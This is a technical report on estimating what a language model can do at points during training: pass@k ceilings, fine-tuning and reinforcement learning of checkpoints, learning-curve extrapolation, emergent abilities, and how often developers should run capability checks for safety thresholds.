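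Pass@k is a practical way to estimate coverage, and the sampled continuations in the previous section apply it to a single step of an agent's run. Pass@k works only if the right answer is hard to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning methods only make a model produce more often what it could already produce occasionally, an effect known as sharpening. They gave base models and their trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems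 solved by one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it went through reinforcement learning on competition math.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

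The single-attempt score on test problems nearly tripled, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by 5 points. The base model solved 23 of 30 problems from a 2024 math competition, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Programming was an exception, as the trained model solved 20 of about 50 problems, including one that its starting model had not solved.

Some of the base models' correct math answers could be lucky guesses, since the grader checks only the final answer. To test this, Yue and colleagues removed the competition problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then read its solutions to the hardest remaining ones. Excluding one unclear case, they found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems the model had solved.

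If reinforcement learning only sharpens, a base model's pass@k at a large k is a rough ceiling on its later single-attempt score. This ceiling can be a poor prediction of that score. In the table, the base model's 69% is 41 points above what the trained model achieved. A ceiling would still be valuable for a safety decision, because if it were below a capability threshold, no amount of this training could take the model across that threshold.

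Full elicitation can use other methods, though. Yue and colleagues tested a model that another developer had distilled, meaning fine-tuned on answers from a stronger model, and it outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. Each attempt in their tests was a single answer, with no feedback. They suggest that agents which act, see the result and try again might learn things their base models can't do.

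A low pass@k is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be about 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% interval). In one of the reinforcement learning runs described below, the model attempted each training question 320 times and also learned from thousands of similar questions, so it could find successes that a developer's sample had missed.

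### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them math, and saved checkpoints during training. They then trained separate copies of each checkpoint with reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, or supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning.

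After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the base model solved about 2% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K on the first attempt, even with eight solved examples in the prompt. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onward, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The original 2% score gave developers little reason to expect either result.

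Reinforcement learning on the base checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that this sharpening is a side effect of the earlier fine-tuning, which had already shown the model solutions to the same questions.

Earlier fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' math experiments also started from base models with no separate fine-tuning stage, and the trained models still fell behind the base models at 256 attempts. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Yue and colleagues found that base models overtake trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so a trained model can be ahead at 32 and behind at 256. The experiments also started from different models, and a barely trained small model has more left to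 learn than a finished model seven times its size.

The dispute mostly affects how a developer should interpret a failure. If Bansal and colleagues are right, a base model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task might still learn it through reinforcement learning, so pass@k is not an upper limit on what the model could do after training. On either view, if a checkpoint solves such a task even once in 200 genuine attempts, the developer should assume that post-training could make it far more reliable.

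Pass@k might also help rank checkpoints even if it isn't a ceiling. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterward, and they suggest using the initial score as a low-compute test of whether the training will work. For GSM8K, all the checkpoints came from one pretraining run, so the number of pretraining steps might have predicted the results just as well. The comparison on MATH is more informative because it includes two further pretraining runs, one with a larger model and one with more math in its data.

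Those runs also show how much the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on the text a model has already been trained on. On MATH, reinforcement learning alone did worse than the full sequence throughout pretraining. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy text increased the gains from reinforcement learning, whereas increasing the model's size to 4 billion parameters raised the base scores but not those gains. Two models with similar overall ability could therefore respond very differently to training on a dangerous subject if one had already been trained on much more text about it.

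Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed depending on the random seed, the number that determines chance events such as which answers the model samples. In one pair of runs from the same checkpoint, the rewards during training were nearly identical, but on held-out questions one run never got beyond the 10% reward for correct formatting, and its pass@32 on GSM8K fell. The reported gains come from the favorable seeds. A developer that tries reinforcement learning once on an early checkpoint and sees no improvement should therefore repeat the trial with other seeds before concluding that the model can't learn the skill.

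### How well many attempts predict later scores

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether pass@k after supervised fine-tuning predicts performance after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, on math in many different ways, then applied reinforcement learning. They compared how well pass@1 and pass@64 after fine-tuning predicted the ranking of the final scores, averaged over seven math benchmarks. Across all their experiments, they trained hundreds of models and used more than a million GPU-hours. The table shows the rank correlations.

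| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and repetitions | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and repetitions | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@1 was a worse predictor because some kinds of fine-tuning raise it without preparing the model for reinforcement learning. Training on the same examples eight times gave a higher pass@1 than training on them twice, but a worse result after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions had a similar effect. The model learns these solutions quickly because they resemble what it already writes, but it then gains less from reinforcement learning.

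Pass@64 also helped predict the scores themselves. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to half of the fine-tuned models and used it to predict the final scores of the other half. When the choice of examples varied, pass@64 explained 92% of the variation in Llama's final scores and 98% in Mistral's. When the amount of training varied, it explained 87% for Llama but only 57% for Mistral, with a large uncertainty. A developer could calibrate the check by running the full post-training on a few models and fitting a line. The line would apply only to similar models given the same post-training.

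All the starting points were fine-tuned copies of finished models, so the experiment doesn't test whether pass@64 works on pretraining checkpoints. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R2*, come closer. At Meta, they trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens and monitored a quantity they call sampling lift:

sampling lift = pass@16 − pass@1

The lift, pass@16 minus pass@1, measures how much a model can do but doesn't do reliably. Early in training, both scores rose quickly. Later, pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 leveled off or fell, so the lift shrank. The gains from post-training shrank over the same period. The lift is ambiguous on its own because it is zero both for a model that fails everything and for one that solves everything.

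Zhao and colleagues therefore combined it with ordinary benchmark scores. They took a checkpoint every 50,000 steps, gave each one the same post-training and measured its score on BFCL, a test of how well models call software functions. They then fitted a formula to predict that score from the state of the checkpoint beforehand:

predicted BFCL score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + w₂₁ × sampling lift

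Here x₁ to x₂₀ are the checkpoint's scores on 20 benchmarks. At that spacing, a run has only nine checkpoints before step 500,000, so many sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. To choose among them, the researchers used ridge regression, which minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty for large weights. The penalty spreads the weight across related benchmarks.

They fitted the formula only to checkpoints from before step 500,000, then used it to predict the post-trained scores of later ones. The predictions followed the measured scores. This test suits a developer in the middle of a run, who has to predict later checkpoints from earlier ones. It is easier to pass when scores are leveling off, though, because a prediction of no further change would also be nearly right.

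The four coding benchmarks carried 37.7% of the total weight, more than the benchmarks for any other subject. The plain average of the benchmarks could keep rising after post-trained performance had stalled. A developer would have to repeat the whole fitting process for a dangerous skill.

### Fine-tuning 23 checkpoints

*No Second Run* describes the largest published comparison of short fine-tuning within one run, which comes from the 801-30B project. The Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI pretrained a 30-billion-parameter model on 11.8 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned copies of 23 checkpoints on the same 6.33 billion tokens, nearly all math, science and code. The 13 earlier checkpoints followed instructions less well, so the team trained them on this data twice and the 10 later ones once. Scores from the two groups are therefore not comparable.

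All this fine-tuning used about 228 billion tokens, or 2% of the pretraining total. Fine-tuning a single checkpoint for one pass over the data used about 0.05% of that total.

The base scores would have misled anyone who used them to judge progress. Between steps 123,000 and 210,000, as the model trained on almost 3 trillion tokens, the base scores stayed near 61 while the fine-tuned scores rose from 65.34 to 66.83.

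| Training step | Base score | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 123,000 | 60.96 | 65.34 |
| 138,000 | 60.94 | 65.98 |
| 159,000 | 61.41 | 66.22 |
| 180,000 | 61.31 | 65.98 |
| 195,000 | 60.92 | 66.61 |
| 210,000 | 60.76 | 66.83 |

The same thing happened later in the run, between steps 243,000 and 345,000, when base scores stayed around 65 while fine-tuned scores rose from 70.54 to 72.93.

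The team fine-tuned each checkpoint with only one random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. The overall rise is more convincing, because the later checkpoint has the higher fine-tuned score in 13 of the 15 possible pairs in the table, with one tie and one reversal. It is less clear whether fine-tuning itself revealed the progress, because the base score averages 22 benchmarks and the fine-tuned score averages a different set of 13. The second set may have had more room for improvement, and finding out would require running the same benchmarks before and after fine-tuning.

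The rank correlation of 0.796 between base and fine-tuned scores for the 13 earlier checkpoints (against 0.438 for the 10 later ones) makes the base scores look more useful than they were. The six checkpoints in the table come out ahead of the other seven on both measures, and this accounts for much of the agreement. Among the six themselves, the correlation is about −0.55, so a developer choosing between them would have done better to prefer the lower base score. (Six checkpoints are too few to show that the true relationship is negative.)

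Base scores predict the ranking after fine-tuning much better when the models come from different developers. The team applied the same short fine-tuning to its own finished base model and five others, whose average base scores ranged from 56 to 77. On 13 standard benchmarks, fine-tuning did not change the models' ranking. On five less common tests of long documents, factual knowledge and learning from context, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning fell from third place to last, and the rank correlation between base and fine-tuned scores was 0.60.

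The same checkpoint of the 801-30B model also got very different scores depending on whether the team gave it solved examples, asked it questions directly or measured the likelihood of the answers, and the best format changed during training. The team therefore ran every available format and kept the highest score for each benchmark. Developers can use this simple form of elicitation on every checkpoint without additional training.

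### Extrapolating a learning curve

One score after a short run doesn't show how much further a model would improve with more fine-tuning. The 801-30B team also measured scores at several points during fine-tuning and fitted a line to them:

s(N) = b + k log₁₀(N / N₀)

N is the amount of fine-tuning data so far and N₀ is the amount at the first measurement. The score at that point is b, and k is the number of points gained each time the data increases tenfold. Rearranging gives the amount of data needed to reach a target score s*:

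N* = N₀ × 10^((s* − b) / k)

Suppose model A starts at 30 and gains 20 points per tenfold increase in data, while model B starts at 40 and gains 10. To reach 60, A needs 10^(30/20), or about 32, times the initial data, while B needs 10^(20/10), or 100, times. The two are level at 50, after ten times the initial data, so a developer who stopped before that point would have picked B.

Something similar happened on BFCL. After 55 steps of fine-tuning, the 801-30B model scored 31.32 and Qwen3-30B, an older model of the same size, scored 40.04. The 801-30B model gained 8.62 points per tenfold increase, while Qwen3-30B gained 3.33. The 801-30B model was ahead by step 697 and finished at 48.65, against 46.26 for Qwen3-30B.

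The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the slope because the slope is in the exponent. Model A would need 75 times the initial data to reach 60 if its true slope were 16 instead of 20, and 18 times if it were 24. The forecast also depends on the first score. Lines drawn with the fitted slopes from the two models' scores at step 55 cross near step 2,450, more than three times too late. Fitting the line to several measurements, as the team did, is therefore more reliable than depending on the first one.

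A straight line also can't predict a skill that hasn't appeared yet. On SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3-30B solved nothing at its first three measurements, up to step 120, then reached 8.76% by step 1,922. A developer fitting a line to the first three points would have estimated a slope of zero and concluded that the model would never learn the task. Researchers have used fine-tuning to forecast such delayed rises, but this requires a different method. A rising line also eventually passes 100%, so it must fail for models that already do well.

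The team used these curves only to compare different models and left comparing checkpoints of a single run to future work. N* would be a natural quantity to estimate for a safety decision, since it indicates how much data someone would need to fine-tune a model to a dangerous level. But it would cover only elicitation by fine-tuning, and someone with better data would need less of it.

### What a short run still misses

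The result of a short fine-tuning run depends heavily on its data. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same small model in three ways and measured the share of competition math and software repair problems each version solved.

| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2025 (math) | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) |
|---|---|---|
| Long written reasoning only | 38.3% | 0.0% |
| Records of agents at work only | 2.6% | 25.4% |
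| Both | 37.1% | 27.0% |

A developer who used only the first kind of data would have concluded that the model couldn't work as an agent at all. The 801-30B team's short run used mostly math, science and code, so it gives little evidence about skills outside those areas. To check for a dangerous ability, a developer needs fine-tuning data that teaches something close to it, and such data may be scarce or unsafe to collect.

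Fine-tuning can also hide abilities. Bansal and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on math lowered their model's average score on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left it almost unchanged. A developer that wants to check several abilities should therefore fine-tune a fresh copy of the checkpoint for each one, or mix the data carefully, as Zhao and colleagues did.

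Models that score about the same after a short run can diverge in later training stages. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on two versions of the same kind of data. The first version used another model's conversation format, while the second used the right format and included some solutions by a stronger "teacher" model. The resulting models scored 43.4% and 43.9% on competition math. The next stage trained each model on its own answers, with the teacher's probabilities as the target. The first model then fell to 17.1% and the second rose to 54.9%, a gap of about 38 points that a check after the first stage would have missed.

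Kang and colleagues' results suggest that sampling many answers after the short run, instead of one, could partly solve this problem. It would also add compute to a check that already takes a lot. They drew 256 answers per question to get a stable estimate of pass@64, and for an agent task each of those answers could be a run of many steps.

### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Scores after short fine-tuning can also fall from one checkpoint to the next while the base model improves. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found this in OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter predecessor of Olmo 3. Its base scores rose throughout pretraining, but after instruction tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one at 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions.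 The 3-trillion-token checkpoint did roughly as well as the one at 1.5 trillion.

Springer and colleagues attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to changes as pretraining continues. They added the same amount of random noise to models with different amounts of pretraining, and the noise did more damage to those with more. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so it destroys more of what a heavily trained model has learned. Beyond some amount of pretraining, the extra damage outweighs the extra knowledge. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage, but the model also learns less.

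The public OLMo checkpoints also differed in their learning rates, which could have affected the comparison. The researchers therefore trained small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, and lowered the learning rate to zero over the course of every run. The sensitivity still grew with longer pretraining.

It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in a 7-billion-parameter model up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the 1-billion-parameter model's decline began at 2,300 or more. In the 801-30B project, fine-tuned scores were still rising at 11.5 trillion tokens. Most developers are therefore unlikely to see a large decline, but they can't assume that the last checkpoint is the most capable after fine-tuning. A safe result for the final model doesn't show that an earlier checkpoint is safe, which matters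 if someone could obtain one.

Training settings can have a similar effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) examines weight decay, which pulls a model's weights slightly toward zero at each step. The study covered three levels of weight decay and three learning rates, with nine 1-billion-parameter models in all, each fine-tuned on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay led to better results after fine-tuning, and the model that had done best in pretraining wasn't always the best afterward.

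Learning-rate decay may have the opposite effect. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), lowering the rate at the end of pretraining improves a model's scores at that point but makes it less adaptable. This is hard to reconcile with Qi and colleagues' finding that complete runs did better after fine-tuning than mid-run checkpoints, although repeated data may explain part of that difference. Until someone resolves the conflict, a developer can fine-tune one copy of the model from before the decay and one from after, and use the higher score.

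## Abilities that appear suddenly between checks

Every check described so far measures the model at a single point in training. If an ability appears soon afterwards, the model may be well above a capability threshold at the next check, despite having seemed far below it. Researchers use the term "emergence" for a rise from near-chance to useful performance over a short stretch of training or scale. A score can rise suddenly because the ability itself appeared abruptly, because the scoring rule hid gradual progress, or because the developer changed the training data or method. Testing more often helps with only some of these causes.

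### The argument over emergence

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (as quoted in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, 2026). They added that nobody could have predicted such abilities directly by extrapolating from small models. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If only an exact match counts, a ten-digit answer with one wrong digit scores the same as nonsense. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports that some of the abilities Wei and colleagues had listed improved smoothly under more continuous measures.

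Some jumps remained after researchers changed the measure. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, note that Schaeffer and colleagues still counted 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, as emergent. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that performance on two common benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, still jumped when they measured the probability of the correct answer. They also point out that the outcome people care about may be all-or-nothing. A cyberattack with one failed step may achieve nothing, so a jump caused by the scoring rule can still reflect a sudden increase in danger.

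### Gradual progress that looks sudden

If an agent has to get 20 steps right in a row and succeeds at each one independently with probability p, its chance of completing the task is p²⁰. The table gives the chance of success for tasks of three lengths.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
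| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

If a developer tested the agent at 80% reliability per step and again at 95%, its score on the 20-step task would rise from 1% to 36%, although its reliability per step had risen by less than a fifth. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to strings of tokens. Accuracy on single tokens improves smoothly with model size, but the longer the string a model must get right, the more sudden the improvement looks.

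Measuring success per step would reveal this progress early. To use it as an alarm, the developer has to know which per-step rate corresponds to the capability threshold. If the threshold is 50% success on the whole 20-step task, the per-step rate is 0.5^(1/20), or 96.6%. The rate is 87% for a 5-step task and 98.6% for a 50-step task.

The per-step success rate an agent needs to complete long tasks also depends on the scaffold. If the agent notices when a step fails and can retry it once, each step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)², assuming the two attempts are independent. An agent that is right 80% of the time per attempt then completes 44% of 20-step tasks instead of 1%. With retries, an agent needs to be right only 81.5% of the time per attempt to complete half of these tasks, so an alarm level based on the 96.6% needed without retries would go off much too late.

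Averaging over the steps can also mislead. Suppose the agent gets each of 19 steps right 99% of the time and the remaining step right 5% of the time. Its average is about 94%, for which the formula predicts a 31% success rate, but it actually completes only 4% of the tasks. If it then learned the hard step as well as the others, its success rate would jump to 82% while the average rose by less than 5 points, so the developer would have needed to track that step separately.

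The format of a question can affect how early in training an ability seems to appear. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model's knowledge of facts in several formats during training. The model became competent at completing sentences by step 70,000 and at multiple-choice questions by step 99,000. It needed 868,000 steps for negated multiple-choice questions, and could verify statements only after training on longer texts. A developer using either of the last two formats would have greatly underestimated what the model knew.

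Training loss can't solve this problem either. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) split the loss into losses on individual examples and found many abrupt improvements, which happened at different times and added up to a smooth curve. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), a surprising jump is a reason to look for a better measure of steady progress. But for some abilities, researchers have found little steady progress to measure.

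### Jumps in the ability itself

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a family of small open models with many saved checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and ten training runs of each size with different random seeds. In one task, the model received the numbers 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8 and had to predict that 9 came next. The probability it assigned to the right answer stayed very small, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

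The jump came at different times in different runs. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, but some runs at smaller sizes never did.

The researchers traced the jump to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in a text to another. To continue the sequence, the model needs both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the checkpoint before it, the earlier checkpoint recovered most of the later performance.

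These checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, so the change may have happened gradually between two of them. Wide spacing can also make separate gains look simultaneous, as *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) notes about its own checkpoints.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that chance played a similar role when they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add numbers longer than those in training and a group that couldn't. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size could see a sudden jump. The split remained when the team measured loss instead of exact answers.

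They also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds and trained each version on news mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the data, some versions scored near 0% on MMLU and others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of this difference reflects whether a version learned to answer with a valid letter, so the result is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

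A developer therefore can't assume that a second run with the same recipe will have the same abilities as the first. Small trial runs can also miss an ability by chance. If 30% of runs at a given size acquire it, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of three trial runs will.

### Signs that come before a jump

Measuring a model's internals can sometimes warn a developer that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seed. Each learned induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Howe tracked how strongly any early attention head attended to the previous token, and set an alarm for when this measure reached 0.10.

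Across runs, the timing of the attention measure's alarm had a rank correlation of 0.977 with when induction appeared. A threshold on training loss had the same correlation, though Howe chose the best possible threshold with hindsight. But the attention measure gave a median warning of 975 steps, compared with only 50 for the loss. A check can therefore have a high rank correlation even if it detects an ability only as it appears.

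Howe then fixed the rule and tested it on new runs, predicting that induction would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The prediction was right in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the data, and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. It failed when the training settings changed, because halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the wait. A proportional rule held up better. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came after about 84% of the training needed for the ability to appear, so:

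step at which the ability appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

The attention measure can also cause false alarms. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for a reason other than induction, then trained ten models that could not learn induction. The measure gave a false alarm for all ten. Requiring an early improvement in copying at the same time as the attention signal removed these false alarms.

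*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) used a similar internal sign to predict when an ability would appear, while the ability's score was still flat. The median error was 5% on six models not used to fit the method. Predictions from 200 randomly chosen attention heads were no better than guessing, so the method works only if the developer knows which heads matter. Both studies were by independent researchers and covered simple abilities with known mechanisms, in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. Developers have no comparable sign for a skill as complex as planning a cyberattack.

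### Forecasting emergence by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues developed a method for predicting when an ability will appear that doesn't require knowing the mechanism behind it. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data makes it appear in weaker models still. By measuring this shift at several amounts of data, they could estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

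They describe a model's score as flat until its pretraining loss L falls to some level E, then rising in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score before the ability appears, and A sets how fast it rises afterwards. The level E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fit A, B, k, α and C to the scores of many fine-tuned checkpoints. They then set D to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model should start succeeding without fine-tuning.

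Suppose the fit gives k = 0.1, α = 1 and C = 1.6, using natural logarithms. The ability then appears at a loss of 2.29 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, at 2.06 with 100, and at 1.76 with five examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 would see only chance performance from prompting, but could still forecast the later rise.

To test the method, Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared its predictions with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how much more training compute the first model with the ability used than the weakest set of checkpoints that gave a successful forecast.

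| Task | Compute ratio |
|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 3.9 |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA (commonsense questions) | 1.9 |

In the best cases, the forecasts needed only about a quarter of the compute. A forecast counted as successful if it was within 0.1 of the true loss, a generous margin for large models. In another forecast, for LLaMA 2, a 0.15 drop in loss corresponded to going from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 could mean misjudging the required model size by almost a factor of three.

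That LLaMA 2 forecast was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this because no larger model trained on the same data existed. Later work, including the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), has mostly described the law rather than tested it, so its accuracy on agent tasks remains unknown. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

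The forecast is also the wrong one to use for a safety decision, because it predicts when a model will succeed from a prompt alone, and someone could fine-tune an earlier, weaker model to do the same thing. In the invented example, a model with a loss of 2.0 already has the ability after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, so the developer would need safeguards when the loss reaches 2.0, before the forecast jump.

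### Sudden gains during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the arithmetic of long tasks affects the training itself. A model that almost never completes a task almost never receives a reward to learn from. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked this out for a simplified model that has to take L correct steps:

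success rate ≈ Δ^L

strength of the training signal ∝ Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

Δ is the probability of the correct next step minus the probability of an unrelated wrong one, and the number of possible answers is large. For a 20-step task, the signal is about 25,000 times stronger at Δ = 0.9 than at Δ = 0.5. Progress is therefore very slow at first and fast later, so a plateau followed by a jump can reflect how the model learns as well as how the tester scores it.

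Training on easier tasks can help a model get past a plateau on harder ones. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to multiply whole numbers and tested it every 25 steps. The model exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers, but was still at zero after 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training data included every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths in order, each soon after the one before. When the data included only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the longer problems stayed at zero for long periods. A zero on a hard task is therefore less reassuring when the model is improving on slightly easier versions of it.

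Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, produced a much larger jump. They invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game, so that no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B failed every problem, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because every attempt earned the same reward of zero. They then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were correct, and then the rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

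This is further evidence against treating pass@k as a ceiling, since 128 attempts per problem did not reveal the later ability. Partial scores didn't reliably predict it either. They rose for about 100 steps and then leveled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. On a harder family of puzzles, they also rose and leveled off, but the model never produced a correct program. A developer watching only the partial scores could easily have expected the same outcome in both cases.

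### Jumps after a change in training data

Some abilities appear because the developer adds the data that teaches them. Dong mixed passages of repeated tokens into ordinary text, and the ability being tested appeared in none of the 12 runs below a certain concentration of these passages and in all 10 runs above it. The concentration a model needs can depend on its size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes Gu and colleagues' finding that models learn a fact only if it appears often enough in the data, and that a model ten times larger can learn facts that appear less than a tenth as often. A developer could therefore get new abilities from a larger model without changing the data mix.

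Qin and colleagues provide the most detailed record of such a change in a training run. They used ASAP to test nine checkpoints of their own 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified. The run had five stages, and agent records and longer texts were both introduced in the third.

| Checkpoint | Training length (tokens) | Agent records in data | Tasks solved per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | 8,000 | no | 10.15% |
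| Two-thirds through stage 3 | 32,000 | yes | 22.95% |
| End of stage 3 | 32,000 | yes | 27.30% |
| End of stage 4 | 128,000 | yes | 29.95% |
| End of stage 5 | 256,000 | yes | 30.65% |

The model's behavior changed along with its score. During stage 3, the share of attempts that ended with a usable code change rose from 36% to 64%, and the model tested its work more often. Pass@k rose by similar amounts, so the stage did more than make the model reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

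It's unclear how much of the gain came from the agent records. The stage 2 model had trained on texts of at most 8,000 tokens, and the researchers had to extend its context artificially to run the longer agent tasks. The model may already have had some of the skill but been unable to use it over such a long log. Training two copies of the stage 2 checkpoint, one with only the agent records added and the other with only the longer texts, would separate the effects.

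The team's usual benchmarks would have missed much of the progress within stages. During the last third of stage 3, the agent score rose by 4.35 points while the average of the usual benchmarks rose by 0.09. The corresponding changes in stage 4 were 1.10 and −0.13, although a one-point gain could be noise. But in stage 2, whose data included question answering but no agent records, the usual benchmarks gained 2.31 points and the agent score only 0.73.

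### How far apart checks can be

A jump caused by a planned change is the easiest to prepare for, because the developer knows when the change will happen and can test just before the new stage and again partway through. But in Qin and colleagues' run, three quarters of the stage 3 gain had already occurred by the only checkpoint they tested inside the stage, so even a check at that point would have come late.

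For other jumps, the useful spacing between checks depends on how long before the ability the first warning sign appears. If the sign appears w steps before the ability and the developer checks every s steps, the chance that a check falls between the two is w/s, or 1 if s is no larger than w. This assumes that the ability is equally likely to appear at any point between two checks. With checks every 2,000 steps, Howe's attention measure would give a warning about half the time and the loss threshold about 2.5% of the time. Checking the loss twice as often would raise its rate to only about 5%, so switching to the attention measure would help far more than doubling the number of checks.

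The warning also has to leave enough time for full elicitation, which can take days or weeks. If Howe's proportional rule held in a large model, which nobody has shown, an ability that appeared on day 40 of a steady training run would come with about six days' warning, and one that appeared on day 5 with about 19 hours'. Checks at a fixed interval would then be too sparse early in the run or needlessly frequent later. Spacing them by a constant ratio would make more sense, with each check made when total training is about 19% greater than at the last.

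When a developer knows of no early sign of an ability, checking more often mainly shortens the time between a jump and its discovery. Fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint on the task can reveal some abilities before the unaided model shows them, but whether it does can depend heavily on the training method, as with the puzzles in Sun and colleagues' experiment. In their run, the success rate during the 450 steps before the jump gave no sign that the model would ever succeed.

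## What a missed warning costs and where to set the alarm

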